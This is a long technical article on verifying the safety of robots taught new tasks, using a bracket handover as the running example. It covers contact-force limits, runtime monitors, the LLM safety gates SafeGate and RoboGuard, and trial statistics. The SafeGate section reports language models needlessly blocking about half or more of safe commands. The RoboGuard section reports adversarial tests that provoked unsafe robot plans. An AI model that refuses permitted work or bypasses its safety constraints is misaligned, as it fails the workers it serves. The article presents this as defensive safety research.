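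Suppose the arm swings the bracket into the worker's forearm. The specification's estimate of the robot's effective mass is the load plus half the mass of its moving parts. With a 1.2-kilogram bracket and 16 kilograms of moving parts, that is 9.2 kilograms. The forearm's effective mass in the specification is 2 kilograms, so μ is 1.64 kilograms. For illustration, take a tissue stiffness of 40,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 320 newtons for a brief, blunt impact. The speed limit is then 1.25 metres per second, well above the arm's speed of 0.8 metres per second.

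The force and speed limits are much lower for contact with the edge. Permitted force is permitted pressure multiplied by contact area, and Zanella and colleagues explain that the tabulated forces typically assume an area of no more than about 1 square centimetre. On that reading, a force of 320 newtons corresponds to a pressure of 320 newtons per square centimetre. For an edge area of 0.02 square centimetres, as in the earlier pressure example, the permitted force is 6.4 newtons. The speed limit falls in proportion, to 0.025 metres per second, and the arm would take 20 seconds to move the bracket half a metre.

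The workplace matters too, because a worker's forearm can't recoil if it is resting against a steel bin. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating m_H as infinite in this case, which makes μ equal to the robot's mass. They point out that ISO/TS 15066 does not include this clamped case in its speed formula.

| What hits the forearm | Forearm free to recoil | Forearm against the bin |
|---|---|---|
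| Flat side of the bracket | 1.25 m/s | 0.53 m/s |
| Sharp edge of the bracket | 0.025 m/s | 0.011 m/s |

A speed of 0.8 metres per second is acceptable for the flat side in the open but too fast near the bin. Both columns use the doubled force limit for brief impacts, which is lenient for a trapped arm.

Half the moving mass is also a rough estimate of the effective mass, which is the mass a person feels in a collision. The effective mass depends on the robot's posture and the direction of impact, and it can be higher or lower than the estimate. Where it is higher, the calculated speed limit is too high. A learned policy may carry the bracket along the demonstrated path with the elbow in a different position, so a checker should compute the effective mass from the planned joint angles and the weight of the load.

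### Where the contact limits run out

Even 0.025 metres per second is not a proven safe speed for the edge, because ISO's limits concern the onset of pain from blunt contact, and a sharp edge can cut. *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (Kirschner, Micheler et al., 2024) notes that the standards advise avoiding edges and corners altogether, which isn't always possible when the job involves screwdrivers or sheet parts.

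To get better evidence, researchers dropped weights fitted with metal wedges, corners and thin sheets onto pig dewclaws and chicken drumsticks, as stand-ins for human hands. They planned tests with masses from 0.5 to 8 kilograms and speeds from 0.2 to 2 metres per second. They checked for damage to skin, muscle and bone after each impact, and used the results of 468 tests to build a database that relates injury to mass, speed and shape. A robot can compute its effective mass and speed directly, whereas installers need costly equipment to measure contact pressure and have to repeat the measurements whenever the application changes.

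Animal specimens are imperfect stand-ins for human hands because heat treatment during slaughter toughens pig skin, and bird bones are hollow. Kirschner and colleagues say the work needs tests on human samples. They also held the specimens in place, and much less is known about collisions in which an edge strikes a hand that is free to move. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) describes first experiments on such collisions, using two pendulums and pig feet, and reports clear differences between the stand-ins for fingers and those for the back of the hand.

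A speed cap doesn't solve the problem either. The final draft of ISO's revised standard included a mode that treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. That speed is ten times the one just calculated for the bracket's edge. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), heavy robots exceed the force limits at 0.25 metres per second, and the rule permits only blunt shapes. For this bracket, the contact calculation is best used to reject the task until someone has covered the edge or arranged for the arm to put the part on a tray.

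ISO incorporated TS 15066 into ISO 10218-2 in 2025. Hartmann and colleagues report that the separation formulas are now binding. The body limits keep their old values but are in an annex that is formally only informative. The main text still refers to this annex and requires installers to measure forces and pressures. Contact with the face or head needs a specific risk assessment.

These rules belong to a standard for industrial robots. Its first part, on the robots themselves, excludes medical robots, service robots that interact with the public, consumer products for the home, and machines that lift or carry people. It also excludes military, police, underwater and space uses. It therefore doesn't cover a household robot that learns to pass someone a kitchen knife. It excludes some surroundings too, including explosive atmospheres, so teaching a factory arm to handle open solvent could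 put the arm outside the standard's scope without any change to the machine.

### Turning the claims into conditions a monitor can check

A runtime monitor needs conditions precise enough for a computer to test. In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby suggests finding them in the assumptions of the assurance case, in the system's behaviour during tests, and in the safety claims.

With suitable sensors, a system can monitor the assumption that nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second. A violation does not always mean danger, since someone may be running past on the far side of the room. Rushby accepts responses that range from recording the event to starting a recovery. But some assumptions can't be monitored directly. On a Boeing 777 near Perth in August 2005, the unit that supplies the autopilot with air and motion data restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty. Its restart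 procedure was designed for at most one faulty accelerometer, and the autopilot began responding to essentially random inputs. A system can't always detect which of its parts have failed. Similarly, a robot can't directly check that its camera has located the worker's hand correctly if that camera is its only source of information.

Monitoring against past tests can catch some problems that no written assumption covers. Engineers record patterns that held throughout testing, and the monitor raises an alarm when the running system departs from them. If the grip force stayed between 20 and 30 newtons in every practice handover, a reading of 45 newtons would trigger the alarm. An alarm may indicate a fault or only a situation that the tests missed. Rushby suggests only logging the alarm when a gap in the tests is the more likely explanation.

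This approach depends on thorough testing, which critical aircraft software undergoes. An arm that learned the handover this morning has done only a handful of practice runs. Many harmless variations will set off the alarm, and a mistake made in every practice run will count as normal.

Rushby expects monitors to give the most definite warnings when they check safety claims about the whole system. Certified software nearly always meets its detailed requirements, so a monitor that checks those will rarely find anything. For the arm, a useful condition would be "the arm never moves an exposed edge within 31 centimetres of a hand". A condition such as "the gripper controller acknowledges every command" would be less useful, because it could stay true throughout an accident.

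A monitor cannot guarantee every rule that people's safety depends on. Computer scientists call a condition of the form "nothing bad happens" a "safety property", and one of the form "something good eventually happens" a "liveness property". These terms are misleading here, because people's safety can also depend on a liveness property. A monitor can enforce the rule about the exposed edge by blocking any movement that would break it. But if the rule is that the gripper eventually lets go, a monitor can never detect a violation, because the gripper might still open later.

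Rushby gives the example of an Airbus A340 whose engines ran out of fuel while its other tanks still held some. The system failed to meet a liveness property, which required it to eventually pump fuel to where the engines needed it. Rushby proposes adding a deadline. If the pumps must run at least once an hour, an hour without pumping is a definite violation that a monitor can report. He says engineers could also have monitored the minimum fuel level in the tanks feeding the engines, or the distribution of fuel between tanks.

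For the bracket, "the gripper eventually releases" could become "the gripper releases within 0.3 seconds of the worker taking hold". Someone has to choose that figure, and the robot needs a sensor that can distinguish a firm hold from a light touch. Even then, the deadline only makes a failure detectable. If the gripper hasn't opened after 0.3 seconds, stopping the arm leaves the worker pulling on a sharp piece of steel, while forcing the gripper open may drop it on her foot.

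## Checking hazards and plans before the first run

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeGate, a system for robots that plan with a large language model. SafeGate examines each request before the robot plans how to carry it out. A language model lists the hazards, hand-written templates specify how to prevent them, and fixed rules determine whether the task may go ahead. If the task is allowed, SafeGate writes a contract for it, checks the plan against the contract and monitors the run.

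Obi and colleagues adopt ISO's chain from hazard to hazardous situation to harm. They call a command safe if carrying it out leads to none of the foreseeable hazardous situations. A command can therefore count as safe because nobody foresaw the danger, so the judgment depends heavily on how SafeGate lists the foreseeable situations.

### How SafeGate finds hazards

The language model receives the command, a profile of the person the robot serves, and descriptions of the scene and the robot's capabilities. It then fills in a 12-cell matrix of three levels of analysis and four categories of hazard. At the task level, the model considers only the command and identifies what would be dangerous about this action with this object in any setting. The deployment level adds the scene. The user level adds the person's profile, and the model has instructions to record any missing information about the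 person instead of assuming that it is harmless.

The four hazard categories are physical, psychological, operational and consequential. Psychological hazards include fear and loss of privacy. An operational hazard arises when a task exceeds the robot's abilities or sensors. A consequential hazard is one the robot leaves behind after a successful action, such as an object that somebody later trips on.

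For the bracket, the model should identify a physical hazard at the task level, which is that the steel edge could cut the worker. From the scene, it should add that the bin could trap her forearm. The gripper may also be unable to hold the bracket with its edge facing away from her, which is an operational hazard. At the user level, the model should note that nobody has said whether she is wearing gloves. For each hazard, it records how the harm would occur, how severe it would be, whether anything can prevent it, and the model's confidence. It also marks which missing facts are critical.

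SafeGate next matches each hazard to a template. A template covers one class of hazard and contains the conditions that prevent it, with blanks for the objects and people involved. Obi and colleagues wrote the first set, drawing on ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. These templates are for homes, so a factory would need its own.

### Authorise, defer or reject

SafeGate decides by checking the rules below in order and applying the first one that fits. It does not use a language model for this step. By default, "severe" means a severity of high or critical.

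| Order | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing can prevent a severe hazard | Reject |
| 2 | It is unclear whether anything can prevent a severe hazard | Defer and ask the user |
| 3 | A hazard matches no template | Defer until someone adds a template |
| 4 | A critical fact is missing | Defer and ask the user |
| 5 | The model is unsure about a hazard of critical severity | Defer and ask the user |
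| 6 | None of the above | Authorise |

An order to throw a knife at someone fails the first rule. If the bracket's edge matches a template, the unanswered question about gloves triggers the fourth rule, so SafeGate asks the worker. The model then repeats its analysis using her answer.

With fixed rules, an engineer can see which rule produced a decision and why. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct humanoid robots, also recommends fixed monitors for the hard limits, because the models can refuse safe actions or commit outright safety violations.

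But the rules depend on ratings from a language model, and they have a gap. If a hazard matches a template and can't be prevented, but the model rates it as only moderately severe, the first five rules don't apply and the sixth authorises the task. Obi and colleagues write that every identified hazard is preventable when the last rule applies, but the published rules don't ensure this. If the model rated a cut palm as "moderate", the rules could therefore authorise the handover.

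### A contract for the bracket

After authorising a task, SafeGate fills in the blanks of the matching templates and combines their conditions into a contract with three parts. Invariants must hold in every state of the task. Guards must hold before a particular kind of action. Abort conditions describe dangers that must never occur, and the robot halts if one does. The table shows a possible small contract for the bracket.

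| Part | Condition | When SafeGate checks it during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | While the arm moves with the bracket, the edge stays more than 31 cm from every hand | After each action |
| Guard on "carry" | The worker's forearm is clear of the steel bin | Before the arm carries the bracket |
| Guard on "open gripper" | The arm is standing still and the worker is holding the blunt end | Before the gripper opens |
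| Abort condition | The bracket is slipping in the gripper | Before and after each action |

SafeGate gives the contract to the planner as written instructions and then checks the resulting plan, because a planner may ignore instructions. The check is a symbolic execution: the software works through the plan on paper, so to speak, and records what would be true after each action. A plan with actions a₁ to a_L produces states s₀ to s_L. Writing s ⊨ φ for "condition φ is true in state s", the plan passes if:

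- sᵢ ⊨ φ for every invariant φ and every state sᵢ
- sᵢ₋₁ ⊨ g for every guard g on the type of action aᵢ
- sᵢ ⊭ α for every abort condition α and every state sᵢ

SafeGate uses Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, to enforce these constraints.

In the plan "grasp the bracket, carry it to the worker, open the gripper, withdraw", the arm is standing still after the second action, but nobody is holding the bracket. The guard on opening the gripper is false in that state, so the plan fails at the third action, and SafeGate reports that action and the unmet condition. The planner might repair the plan by inserting "wait until the worker is holding the blunt end". If a set number of repairs all fail, SafeGate rejects the task.

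The plan check is good at catching a missing step or a wrong order, but it is much weaker on the invariant about the edge. SafeGate evaluates invariants between actions, when the arm has normally stopped, so a condition that begins "while the arm moves" is true at that point regardless of what happened during the motion. At 0.8 metres per second, the arm could carry the edge past the worker's hand and stop before the next check. Checking this condition requires a monitor that runs continuously during the motion.

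A check made before the first run cannot determine where the operator will stand. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (2025) compares two handovers by the same type of arm. The arm's speed contributed about equally to the hazard in both, and the difference in hazard came from how close the operator stood.

SafeGate's response to a violation is also crude. It halts the robot and blocks every later action so that the planner can't override the stop. This is sensible when the arm is about to start moving, but not always during the release, and the contract provides no way to specify a better response.

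### When no template covers the sharp edge

If the template library has no entry for sharp edges, the third rule applies. The task stops because the model has identified a hazard that SafeGate has no conditions for preventing. SafeGate asks the user to create a new template, and the handover has to wait until one exists, even if the worker provides an answer.

This is the right default, but it requires the person who wanted a bracket to define the class of hazard and write conditions that software can test. A sensible-sounding condition such as "the edge must not point at the person" would still let the arm sweep the edge sideways across her wrist. SafeGate checks whether each condition uses terms from its vocabulary, though an unknown term produces only a warning, and it cannot check whether the conditions would prevent the injury. The new template also stays in the library, so any mistake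 she makes would carry over to every sharp part the robot handles later.

A factory could send these deferrals to a safety engineer instead. The worker would lose some time, but only once for each type of hazard, which seems reasonable.

A wrongly matched template can be more dangerous than a missing one. The model might describe the cut as a kind of collision, and SafeGate would then apply a template that limits the arm's speed. In *ARGOS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found this kind of error in a scenario with a rose and a balloon. A language model treated the rose as an ordinary obstacle and limited the household robot to 0.1 metres per second, but the thorns would still burst the balloon at that speed. Their hazard-finding system, also called ARGOS, first looks up physical properties of the things in the scene. Its list included "thorn", so it limited the force instead.

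The third rule applies only to unmatched hazards that the model identifies. In the worst case, the model omits the edge, the rule isn't triggered, and SafeGate authorises the handover if nothing else is wrong. The same would happen with the open tin of solvent if the model omitted the fumes.

### How SafeGate performed

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on a benchmark of 230 written commands for moving objects, navigating and assisting people. Experts had labelled each command safe, unsafe or ambiguous, and the right response to an ambiguous command is to ask for more information. The published rates are consistent with 83 safe, 100 unsafe and 46 ambiguous commands, which add up to 229 rather than 230.

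They compared SafeGate with two language models that judged each command directly, and with two systems, SELP and RoboGuard, that require a robot's plans to satisfy a set of constraints. SELP takes its constraints from the wording of the command, while RoboGuard derives them from general safety rules, and neither can defer. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all ran on GPT-4o.

| System | Unsafe commands authorised | Safe commands blocked | Ambiguous commands deferred |
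|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 7.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 48.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0% | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 26% | 14.5% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 25.3% | Cannot defer |

Neither SafeGate nor GPT-4o without the matrix, templates and rules authorised any of the unsafe commands. The added structure reduced needless refusals from 40 of the 83 safe commands to 6. This matters because workers will look for a way round a gate that stops half of their harmless requests. The difference between SafeGate and SELP on safe commands could be due to chance (p = 0.109), but SafeGate did clearly better on the unsafe ones.

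SafeGate is weak on ambiguous commands. It deferred on about 13 of the 46 and decided the other 33 itself, although the experts thought it should have asked. GPT-4o on its own deferred on about 42. One of the ambiguous requests is to bring a bottle from the fridge to someone in the bedroom, without saying what is in the bottle. A newly taught task will often leave out such facts, because the teacher can see them and doesn't think to mention them. Obi and colleagues concede that the deferral behaviour needs more work.

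Even with a result of 0 in 100, the true rate of wrong acceptance could still be as high as 3 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, and that assumes the unsafe commands were a random sample of what workers will ask for. They were not, because the benchmark is synthetic. The team that contributed it also wrote the templates, so the hazards in the test may resemble those in the library more closely than the hazards of an unfamiliar workplace would.

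The results from the 30 simulated household scenarios are harder to interpret. Ten had dangers that arise only when harmless elements are combined, ten lacked a crucial fact, and ten involved an action that would leave a danger behind. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard authorised 28 and SELP about half. But every scenario was hazardous, so a gate that refused everything would also have blocked all 30. The team planned to measure how often the robot completed its task but reports no figures for this.

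The trials on a physical robot were meant to test the contracts, the plan check and the monitor. Obi and colleagues describe the results only in words. They say that the templates helped to detect unsafe commands, that the system asked users for new templates when it needed them, and that the invariants were a useful shield. They don't report the number of trials, false alarms or missed violations. The evidence for SafeGate's decisions is moderately good within its benchmark, but the evidence for its contracts is slight. They also didn't test any task that a robot had learned from demonstrations.

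### Turning general rules into temporal logic

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which starts from general rules instead of hazard templates. A designer states the rules in a few sentences, such as "do not harm others" and "stay away from hazardous areas", and lists the commands that the robot can execute. The robot keeps a map of the places it can reach and the objects and people it has detected. A language model, which is never given the user's request, uses the rules and the map to write conditions for the current scene.

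It writes them in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. The symbol G means "always", U means "until" and ¬ means "not". If the map shows a construction area at region 1, the rule about hazardous areas can become:

G ¬goto(region_1)

The robot must never go to region 1. Ravichandran and colleagues worked with a wheeled robot, but the notation would also suit the arm if it had a command for checking the worker's grip:

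¬release(bracket) U confirm_hold(worker)

The arm must not release the bracket until it has confirmed that she is holding it.

RoboGuard joins all the conditions into one formula and converts it into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as the software reads each action in the plan. For the bracket, the automaton starts in the state "not confirmed" and stays there while the robot grasps and carries. Confirming the worker's hold moves it to "confirmed", which is an accepting state. A release before confirmation moves it to "violated", and no later action can move it out. The plan "grasp, carry, release" therefore ends in "violated", while "grasp, carry, confirm, release" ends in "confirmed". RoboGuard sends the robot any plan that ends in an accepting state. Otherwise, the robot has to follow the safety conditions instead of the plan.

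When testers tried to provoke dangerous behaviour, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from over 92 per cent to below 3 per cent, without blocking safe tasks.

Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that, whatever plan the language model proposes, the plan π that leaves RoboGuard satisfies the generated conditions φ, written π ⊨ φ. To conclude that the worker is safe, one would also have to know that every plan satisfying φ keeps her from harm. The theorem doesn't cover this step, and logic alone can't prove it, because it depends on physical facts about steel and hands and on what the designer meant by "harm". For example, if φ contains only the condition about confirming her hold, a plan that presents the sharp edge first satisfies φ, even though she could cut her palm.

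Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and one of their experiments shows its effect. RoboGuard's language model normally reasons step by step before it writes the conditions. When the researchers removed that reasoning, the share of unsafe plans that got through rose from 4.3 to 12.8 per cent. When they also made the model's output more random, the share reached 25.7 per cent. The theorem applied to every version, and only the quality of the conditions had changed. The researchers trace the remaining failures to missing or unsuitable conditions, for instance when the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

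The same explanation probably accounts for much of the gap between RoboGuard's own results and its results in the SafeGate benchmark, where it authorised 39 per cent of unsafe commands. Its three general rules worked well against obviously harmful requests, but less well against ordinary errands made dangerous by a detail. Most unsafe tasks that a well-meaning worker teaches a robot will be of the second kind.

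RoboGuard's temporal logic formulas describe which actions happen and in what order, so they don't express how fast the arm swings or how hard it grips. Ravichandran and colleagues say that robots whose dynamics are critical to safety may need another formal language.

### Automated and expert hazard analysis

Both gates depend on a language model to notice what could go wrong, so the quality of automated hazard analysis limits how safe they can be. The closest comparison for a robot task is a tool described in *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. A safety engineer first corrects the system description, and a language model with access to safety documents then proposes hazards. In one limited case of people and machines working together in manufacturing, the tool produced better hazard lists than an ordinary language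 model and took less expert effort than a workshop. Its lists were still less complete than those that experts produced alone, though Fraunhofer gives no figures for the shortfall. They fell short even with an engineer checking each stage, which would not happen at a gate on the factory floor.

In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) had ChatGPT carry out risk analyses under ISO 12100 for four kinds of machine, including autonomous transport vehicles. The results agreed completely with the reference analyses, but only after experts had corrected ChatGPT over several rounds. The title refers to a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language, and ChatGPT may likewise have relied on the experts' corrections. The agreement shows that ChatGPT and experts can work together on these analyses, but it is weak evidence of what ChatGPT would have found by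 itself. ChatGPT did also suggest some scenarios that were missing from the references.

A larger study, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compared nine recent language models with certified engineers, using 3,000 industrial hazard analyses of a single car malfunction, unintended drive force. With worked examples in the prompt, every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for reproducing the chain of events behind the hazard was 0.2.

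The models were also poor at rating risk. Engineers in the car industry derive a safety grade from the severity of the harm, the driver's exposure to the situation and the chance of controlling it. Wu and colleagues scored the models' grades using macro-F1, which gives rare grades the same weight as common ones and equals 1 for perfect answers. The best model scored 0.261. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, the share of cases they wrongly rated as needing no special safety measures rose from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent.

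Step-by-step reasoning helped RoboGuard's model write conditions but made other models worse at grading risk, so letting a model reason for longer may not make a gate safer. The car results apply to robot arms only by analogy, but SafeGate's rules use the same kind of severity rating to choose between rejecting, deferring and authorising. Until someone tests those ratings on robot tasks, a cautious designer would let the model propose hazards but would take the severity of each class from the hand-written templates.

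Supplying the model with physical facts seems to help it find unusual hazards. Three human reviewers scored a sample of 108 scenarios from the ARGOS experiments. For uncovering rare or hidden risks, they gave ARGOS 7.26 points out of 10, a plain language model 6.43 and the same model with step-by-step reasoning 5.29. In one of the better ARGOS scenarios, a robot carries hot soup near a running child. An emergency stop would prevent a collision but slosh the soup over the child. However, Chen and colleagues had experts write the table of physical properties by hand, and the reviewers judged only the hazards that ARGOS produced, not the ones it missed. A language model scored the same scenarios about 1.5 points higher than the humans did, which is a reason to distrust tests of hazard analysis that use one model to grade another's output.

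Adding a human reviewer may help less than it appears to. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that an AI-written hazard list narrows the reviewer's own search, because reviewers spend most of their time checking the list and tend to doubt themselves when they think of a hazard that isn't on it. The paper presents a theory based on earlier research into how people use automation, and its figures for safety analysis are estimates. Still, its advice is easy to follow. It recommends that the person write down hazards first and the model add to them afterwards. A gate could have the worker, who has handled the bracket and knows about the edge, enter what might hurt her in this job before it displays its own list.

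### Wrong scenes and unreadable motion

Every check described so far starts from a description of the scene. The SafeGate benchmark supplied that description as text, so it measured how well the system reasons about a scene, not how well a robot perceives one. If the robot mistakes the bracket for a box, Z3 will confirm a plan that is safe only for a box. Ravichandran and colleagues say that their method requires an accurate map and that a badly corrupted one would cause safety failures.

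A correct description can also become outdated. In one of RoboGuard's real-world trials, the map contained no people at first, so the system generated no conditions about them until the robot detected a person. A check run only once, before the start, would have lacked that condition. RoboGuard's check takes a single query to a language model, so repeating it whenever the map changes is practical for a slow wheeled robot. Repeating it is less practical during a handover, when a hand can cross the last 30 centimetres in a fifth of a second.

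Tasks taught by demonstration raise another difficulty because SafeGate and RoboGuard take text as input, and a worker who guides the arm through five handovers may not have said anything. A person or another model has to summarise the lesson as "hand over the bracket". That summary leaves out which end comes first, how the arm swings past the bin and what makes the gripper open, so the gate would approve it without checking these parts of what the robot would do.

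A vision-language-action model weakens the plan check most, because it produces no list of steps that software could execute symbolically. A gate can still examine the request and the surroundings, and it can treat the whole learned handover as a single action with guards at the start. It would block the handover if the worker's arm was against the bin or the edge had no cover. But it cannot apply a guard to opening the gripper, because the opening is no longer a separate action in a plan.

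Some of this problem remains even when the plan is readable. "Carry the bracket to the worker" is one line of text, but many robots use a learned policy to perform it. The symbolic check assumes that the action does what its name says and that the bracket arrives where the plan puts it. The proof is the same whether that happens nine times in ten or 999 times in 1,000, although the difference matters a great deal to the worker.

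## Measuring how reliably the robot performs the new task

Distinguishing a policy that works nine times in ten from one that works 999 times in 1,000 requires running it many times and counting the failures. Ten trials are too few, because a policy that fails at one handover in ten still has about a one-in-three chance of getting through them without a failure.

### What to count as a failure

Robot researchers usually record a failure when the robot doesn't complete its task. Task failure is different from harm, as the possible results of a bracket handover show.

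| | Nobody is hurt | The worker is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| The robot completes the handover | She takes the blunt end and the arm withdraws | She gets the bracket, but its edge cuts her palm |
| The robot fails at the handover | The arm freezes half a metre away, still holding the bracket | The gripper drops the bracket on her foot |

A success rate depends only on the row, so it doesn't measure the worker's safety, which depends on the column. Further training might eliminate the drops without making the cuts any less frequent. A policy that always froze at a distance would keep the worker safe without ever completing the task.

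Rather than wait for injuries, an assessor can count the hazardous events that lead to them, such as the gripper opening before anyone has hold of the bracket. A dummy hand with force sensors could take the worker's place in many of these trials. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting near misses, missed failures and delays in intervening, as well as the frequency and severity of violations. They also warn that if the records leave out human help, a policy can look safe on its own when it isn't. If the worker nudges the bracket straight in four trials and nobody records it, those trials count as unaided successes.

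### What a series of clean trials shows

Suppose the policy fails each trial with probability p. The chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one minute per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 minutes |
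| 50 | 5.8% | 50 minutes |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 5 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 50 hours |
| About 3 million | One in a million | 5.7 years without a break |

After 50 trials without a failure, 5.8 per cent is a 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate may be far lower, but a policy with a rate above 5.8 per cent would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of completing all 50 trials. Failures raise the bound quickly. To support a bound of 1 per cent, the team needs 299 trials if there are no failures and 473 if there is one.

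Whether a 1 per cent failure rate is good enough depends on what happens when the robot fails. At 100 handovers a shift, it means about one failure per shift, which is tolerable if the arm freezes but unacceptable if it cuts someone. Six years of testing is impractical for a newly taught task. Trials can therefore support a claim about ordinary failures, but a claim that serious injuries are extremely rare has to depend mainly on other measures, such as covering the sharp edge or limiting the arm's speed.

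The formula also holds only if each trial has the same chance of failure, whatever happened in the others, and the trials resemble the robot's future work. If the team runs 50 handovers within an hour, all with one bracket from one spot in the tray, it is nearly repeating the same trial 50 times.

Suppose a tenth of all handovers happen in low afternoon sun, and glare on the steel makes the policy fail at half of those. The overall failure rate is then at least 5 per cent, but a team that tests only in the mornings could run 3,000 trials without seeing a failure. A left-handed worker could have a similar effect, as could a deeper tray that changes the angle at which the bracket lies. Eder and colleagues point out that people's performance also varies with fatigue, stress and inattention, so even the same worker may reach differently at the end of a shift.

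Seemingly small changes in setup can greatly affect reliability. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) tested learned policies for picking up sweets with a Franka arm, a common research robot. They moved objects by up to 5 centimetres from their positions in the demonstrations, turned them by up to 30 degrees and started the arm from unusual positions. Under these conditions, the policies succeeded in only 20 to 25 per cent of real runs.

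A team can choose the tray positions, times of day and workers for its trials at random from the conditions the robot will meet. It can also limit the approval to the conditions it tested, and have the pre-execution gate defer the task when the tray or the worker changes. The second option requires fewer trials, but it only works if the gate can detect the change.

### Many tasks and many versions

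A robot that learns on site will collect tasks, and the risk of failure adds up across them. Zhou and colleagues give the relevant rule for a robot that goes through repeated rounds of learning, and it applies equally to a list of tasks. Let V_k be the event that the robot fails at task k, and let δ_k be a valid upper bound on its probability. Then:

Pr(V₁ or V₂ or … or V_K) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

If the robot performs twenty tasks once each, and each has a failure probability of at most 1 per cent, the chance of at least one failure is at most 20 per cent. This limit holds even if the failures are not independent, because overlap between them only lowers the true figure. If they were independent and each had a probability of exactly 1 per cent, the chance would be about 18 per cent. To keep the total below 1 per cent, the team would have to show that each task's failure probability is at most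 0.05 per cent, which takes about 6,000 trials per task without a failure.

The team also can't be 95 per cent confident that all twenty bounds hold, because each may be wrong with a probability of up to 5 per cent. To reach that overall confidence, it needs 99.75 per cent confidence in each bound, which raises the number of failure-free trials needed for a 1 per cent bound from 299 to 597 per task.

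Zhou and colleagues add that each bound must remain valid while the robot keeps learning, so retraining may invalidate the sum. They also point out that physical risk builds up during rejected trials, resets and recoveries. More testing gives better evidence but exposes anyone nearby to more runs of an unproven policy.

Using the same trials to choose a policy and to estimate its failure rate can make the policy look more reliable than it is. Suppose the worker trains twenty versions of the handover, each of which fails 8 per cent of the time. Any single version has a 1.5 per cent chance of completing 50 trials without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is 27 per cent. If she keeps that version and bases her estimate on those 50 trials, she will claim a failure rate below 5.8 per cent when the true rate is 8 per cent.

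She could correct for the twenty attempts by replacing 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/20, which raises the bound to 11.3 per cent. Or she could choose a version first and then run 50 new trials on it. If the earlier trials also guided the training, the new ones are better evidence, because a policy can become good at the tray positions used in those earlier trials.

Extending a test after a disappointing result has a similar effect. Suppose a team plans 299 trials, sees one failure and continues to 473. If the true failure rate is exactly 1 per cent, extending the test raises the chance of wrongly accepting the policy from 5 to 7.6 per cent.

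Zhou and colleagues explain that even when the test tasks are hidden from the learning system, the test scores can influence which updates it proposes or keeps. Once a result has influenced an update in this way, it can no longer serve as an untouched final test.

### Trials in a virtual workplace

Simulated trials are cheap and can't injure anyone, and in 2014 Eder and colleagues proposed assessing learned tasks in simulation first. Because people are hard to model, they also considered mixed-reality testbeds, in which engineers replace physical components with virtual ones, step by step and to different degrees. A team could test the real arm with a virtual worker, or have a real worker take brackets from a virtual arm. The second setup would show how a tired or distracted person behaves without putting them at risk.

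Building a virtual workplace has become much quicker since then. Ahmed and Begum took about 20 minutes to make a digital twin, a virtual copy of the robot's surroundings, from 100 photographs. They used Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. They then ran about 500 deliberately disturbed attempts at each task in the twin. About 40 per cent failed, which gave them plenty of failures to study without risking the hardware.

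Another option is a learned world model, a network trained to predict what will happen after an action. Zhou and colleagues accept that such predictions can help screen candidate policies, but hold that simulation alone cannot establish that the hardware is safe. They also warn against using the same learned model to propose and judge actions, since the same prediction error could affect both.

How well simulated results predict real ones has to be tested. Ahmed and Begum ran their two tasks both in simulation and in the real world, with and without their safety monitor.

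| Task | Monitor | Success in simulation (200 runs) | Success on the real arm (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a particular sweet | Off | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Move an object to a bowl | Off | 23.3% | 20.0% |
| Pick a particular sweet | On | 100% | 100% |
| Move an object to a bowl | On | 100% | 100% |

The averages agree to within 5 percentage points, but this is a loose check because, with 50 runs, the margin of error around a 25 per cent success rate is about 12 points either way. Some of the published percentages also can't be exact, since 25 per cent of 50 runs is 12.5 runs.

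Similar averages can hide disagreements about individual runs. Ahmed and Begum report that the twin predicted success for 8 per cent of the grasps that failed in reality. They suggest that its predictions may be too optimistic where contact matters, because it reproduces how the scene looks and how the arm moves, but not contact and friction. This kind of error would matter for the bracket handover, which depends on friction at the moment of release.

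One inequality shows how much simulated trials can add to a safety claim. A real handover can fail only if the simulator predicted the failure or wrongly predicted success:

Pr(real failure) ≤ Pr(simulated failure) + Pr(simulated success but real failure)

Three million simulated runs without a failure would bound the first term, the failure rate in simulation, at one in a million. Bounding the second term, the rate at which the simulator wrongly predicts success, requires running matching handovers in the simulator and on the real arm. After 299 matched pairs without such an error, the bound on the second term is 1 per cent, and the bound on the total is about the same. By this calculation, the simulator does not reduce the number of physical trials needed in the final test. It is more useful earlier, for discarding bad versions and finding the conditions that the physical trials should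 include.

### Setting the threshold for an alarm

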